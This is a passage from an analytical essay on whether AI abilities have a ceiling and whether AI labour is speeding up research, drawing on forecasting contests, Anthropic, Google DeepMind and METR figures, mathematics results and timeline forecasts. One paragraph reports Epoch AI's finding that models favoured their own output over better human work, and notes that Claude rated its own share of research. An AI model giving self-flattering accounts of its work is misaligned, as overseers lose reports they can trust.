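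A small improvement near the limit can also be very valuable. Smith describes the mirrors that Zeiss makes for chip-making machines, which are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. The mirrors are almost a literal example of Chollet's nearly perfect ball. Few companies, if any, can match them.

In a contest, what matters is being better than the opponent. Suppose one player has a 52% chance of winning each round, independently of the others, and whoever wins most rounds takes the whole prize:

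| Rounds | Better player's chance of the prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | over 99.99% |

If each round had its own prize instead, the better player would win only 52 prizes for every 48 the opponent won. As with the chess program, the value of a small edge depends on how prizes are awarded.

### Forecasting contests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, think AI can far surpass people at only a few tasks, such as chess. At other tasks, they expect randomness in the events themselves to cause high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

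AI has at least caught up with skilled human forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. On questions from May to August 2026, the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records.

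A tie between bots and human forecasters does not show how much better either could get. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that forecasting has no absolute scale. A perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be compared with one another. The bots may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or they may continue to improve past the human level.

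The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes the difficulty precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If the true chance is 70%, the professionals say 60% and the bots say 80%, both groups have an expected score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would have an expected score of 0.21, so the two groups are tied even though neither has reached the limit.

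In practice nobody knows p. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 as of October 2025. A perfect forecaster would expect about that score on events with a 9% chance, but a poor forecaster could get it on easier questions. The true chance also depends on the available information, so someone with an unpublished poll could score much better than 0.21 in the example without being more intelligent.

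ForecastBench provides some more direct evidence of a ceiling. On some questions, it gives forecasters the current price in a prediction market, which serves as a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price. But the price already combines the knowledge of many traders, and a small advantage is hard to detect in a limited number of questions. Averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts would be a useful check, because if the averages regularly beat both sides, neither side has reached the limit. In the example, the average is 70%, which is exactly right.

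### Gains without a higher ceiling

Smith still sees three sources of large gains from AI, even if no machine can be as far above people as people are above dogs.

People can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI system. This works well when the copies can do different things, such as designing a thousand different products. It does little for a single exhaustive search, such as trying every possible encryption key, because a million copies can search a key only about 20 binary digits longer in the same time.

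AI could also spread practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Zeiss's skill consists of many small tricks, and each employee knows only some of them. Smith imagines factories that record everything their workers do, so that AI can suggest and test small changes quickly. Each process may have a best possible efficiency, but firms behind the leaders are presumably far from it. The recordings would provide new data, which would relax the limit Smith's argument started from.

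Smith finally suggests that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to state but not for AI to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human language without much success, and then language models learned to write fluently. A system without simple laws may still be predictable, which is a good reply to anyone who treats every complex system as chaotic. Nobody knows whether economies or turbulent air resemble language in this way, and Smith presents this only as a possibility.

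## What happened to research when AI labour became plentiful

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work at the companies that build them and had begun to settle famous problems in mathematics. This is direct evidence of what extra thinking yields, but the published figures measure different things. On a farm, hours of labour are an input, ploughed acres are an intermediate product and bushels of wheat are the result. If seed is short, a tractor could let each worker plough 45 times as many acres but raise the harvest by only half. The law of diminishing returns is about the harvest, so figures for labour or ploughing alone cannot test it.

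### Code

Anthropic now has far more code, an intermediate product of AI research. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's share filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

When the increase was still eightfold, Anthropic itself acknowledged that the figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, Tokenfeed reported. A survey of 130 employees put the gain at fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind two of the company's products, as saying in June that "coding is no longer the bottleneck".

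If Fung is right, still more code should add little. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, checking it and waiting for tests:

| Speed of coding | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.78 |
| 45 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

Going from eightfold to 45-fold makes the whole job only 10% faster. Some of the extra code is probably also worth less than the code people used to write, because engineers who can get code with little effort will ask for tools they would never have written by hand.

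### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks labour, an input to research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, along with figures on oversight and computing power. By the company's own figures, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

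凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. One Claude model investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another rated AI's involvement from zero (none) to five (fully autonomous). Claude "leads" at level four, where it does most of a task from a high-level request and a person only supervises. No category reached level five, but Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work.

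These shares do not measure how much faster the research went. Suppose they match shares of researchers' time. If the 26% that Claude leads took people no time and nothing else changed, researchers would get through about 35% more work. If Claude also doubled their speed on the 64% or so where it collaborates without leading, they would get through 2.4 times as much as before. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with work that people still lead, which the 26% figure does not measure.

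### Google's steady pace

More AI labour did not visibly speed up progress at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, but found no significant acceleration from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

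The two companies' code figures are compatible. An engineer who tells an AI system what to build and asks for corrections has contributed to the change, even if the system wrote every line. Google's other 12% of changes needed no human contribution. If those changes took engineers no time and AI did not speed up the rest, engineers would finish only about 14% more changes than they would without AI.

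The extra labour may have helped even though the index stayed steady. If ideas for AI are getting harder to find, as ideas for chips did, Google needs a growing research effort just to avoid slowing down, and AI may have supplied that growth.

This would reconcile the October report with a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI can be a major factor in progress even if that progress is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that progress had recently sped up, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index. The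 faster release schedule adds little evidence of a speed-up, since a company can release models more often without improving them more each year.

### Outside measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can finish. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

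Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

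METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With progress now at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would have raised the pace by about 70%. Code per engineer rose much more than that, even allowing for the different starting dates. People's decisions or experiments may be limiting progress, improvements may have become harder to find, or much of the extra code may be of little use. The published figures can't separate these causes. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that a fixed input has already stopped the gains.

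There are good reasons to treat the 1.9 as rough. The calculation compares points gained by recent models with points gained by weaker ones, so it assumes a point represents the same amount of progress at both levels. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

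Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators, but METR's range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and two to be meaningful.

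### The effect of growing computing budgets

The public version of the index has also risen faster than its trend. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress at that rate.

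A high score is a result, but it is the result of everything that went into the model, including the chips. Suppose the index rises by 14 points whenever the product of training computing power and software efficiency grows tenfold. Three years could then look like this:

| Growth in computing power | Growth in software efficiency | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 14 points |
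| 10.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 20 points |
| 4-fold | 6.7-fold | 20 points |

In the second row, the developer bought more chips and its researchers were no more productive than before. In the third, software research sped up greatly. The index is the same in both, so a score above trend is not enough to show that AI is accelerating research. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

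METR addressed this problem at Anthropic and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. If so, the figure of 1.9 may understate how much software research sped up. In the first row of the table, software supplies only about 40% of the yearly rise in the index. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in chips, efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, which is more than three times the old rate of software progress. The exact multiple depends on the table's invented numbers, but any steady contribution from chips makes the index speed up less than software does.

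More chips also allow more experiments and more copies of Claude, even if better software alone could not keep the loop going. METR's findings are therefore fairly good evidence that AI labour speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence on whether r is above one, which earlier estimates also left open.

### What the models still did badly

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results on 17 November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on the capability index, so models with similar index scores can evidently differ a good deal as researchers.

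In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses matter more when labour is plentiful. If a thousand copies of a model start from the same ideas and keep the first thing that works, the last 900 will mostly repeat the work of the first 100. This means λ is low in the idea production function, and running more copies does not raise it.

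The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that lets AI choose among many AI-written proposals would tend to choose badly. The finding also calls for caution about Anthropic's 26%, since Claude rated its own share of the work. But it doesn't show that the rating was too high, because judging who did a task is different from judging how good the result is.

Other evidence suggests that Claude's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing one step well is easier than choosing a research question, but a project consists mostly of such steps.

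### Mathematics

If shortages of equipment are what mainly hold research back, AI should achieve more in mathematics, which needs hardly any, and so far it has. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. That followed the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and the new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. That share measures the use of AI rather than its results, such as settling whether an old conjecture is true.

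In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. In their view, a proof is an intermediate product. Understanding also requires mathematicians with time to read it, and AI has not increased their number. This is a serious objection about the value of the new proofs, but it does not support the idea that thinking had little left to achieve, since AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer.

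Famous successes are also an unrepresentative sample, because failed attempts get less attention. Yam News reported that several of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, though OpenAI had published partial results on the last two.

Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A line through two solutions whose coordinates are fractions usually passes through a third, so a few such solutions can generate infinitely many. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite set. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. AI-assisted searches raised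 it from 29 to 32 between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

Three steps in about four months is fast by past standards. But the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled whether ranks have a limit. If they do, the search will end however much labour goes into it. The extra labour produced more of what people already knew how to do, which resembles Epoch AI's finding about existing ideas. 3SUM is a clear counterexample, because Claude found an algorithm that used a method specialists had missed.

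Mathematics also differs from most research in that a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and easily discard the failures. A developer with an idea for training a better model may have to train one to check it. The record in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that plentiful AI labour can solve hard problems when solutions are easy to check, but weaker evidence about AI research.

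### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the one with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

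The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position three days later, largely because of what had happened in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main assumption is that AI development will follow the same course as mathematics, even though checking results is slower and needs chips.

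In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, who helped estimate r for computer chess, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is well below the AI Futures Project's range, even though Erdil's forecast covers an extra year. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect it later, because they think people will keep some jobs for at least several decades.

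People can differ this much over the same evidence because they disagree about what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029, then learn that one laboratory is progressing twice as fast as before. The first thinks this speedup is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not, so should raise their estimate to 56%. The second thinks the speedup is only 1.2 times as likely, because AI would speed up the easy parts of the work in either case, so should raise theirs to 23%.

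The second forecaster has the better argument if we consider only the doubling. The engineer whose coding became 45 times as fast worked almost twice as fast overall, and faster coding alone could never have added much more. To pass that limit, the engineer would need AI to take over the deciding and checking as well. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% within six months. If Claude's ratings of its own work are roughly right, that rise supports the shorter forecasts better than the speed-up does.
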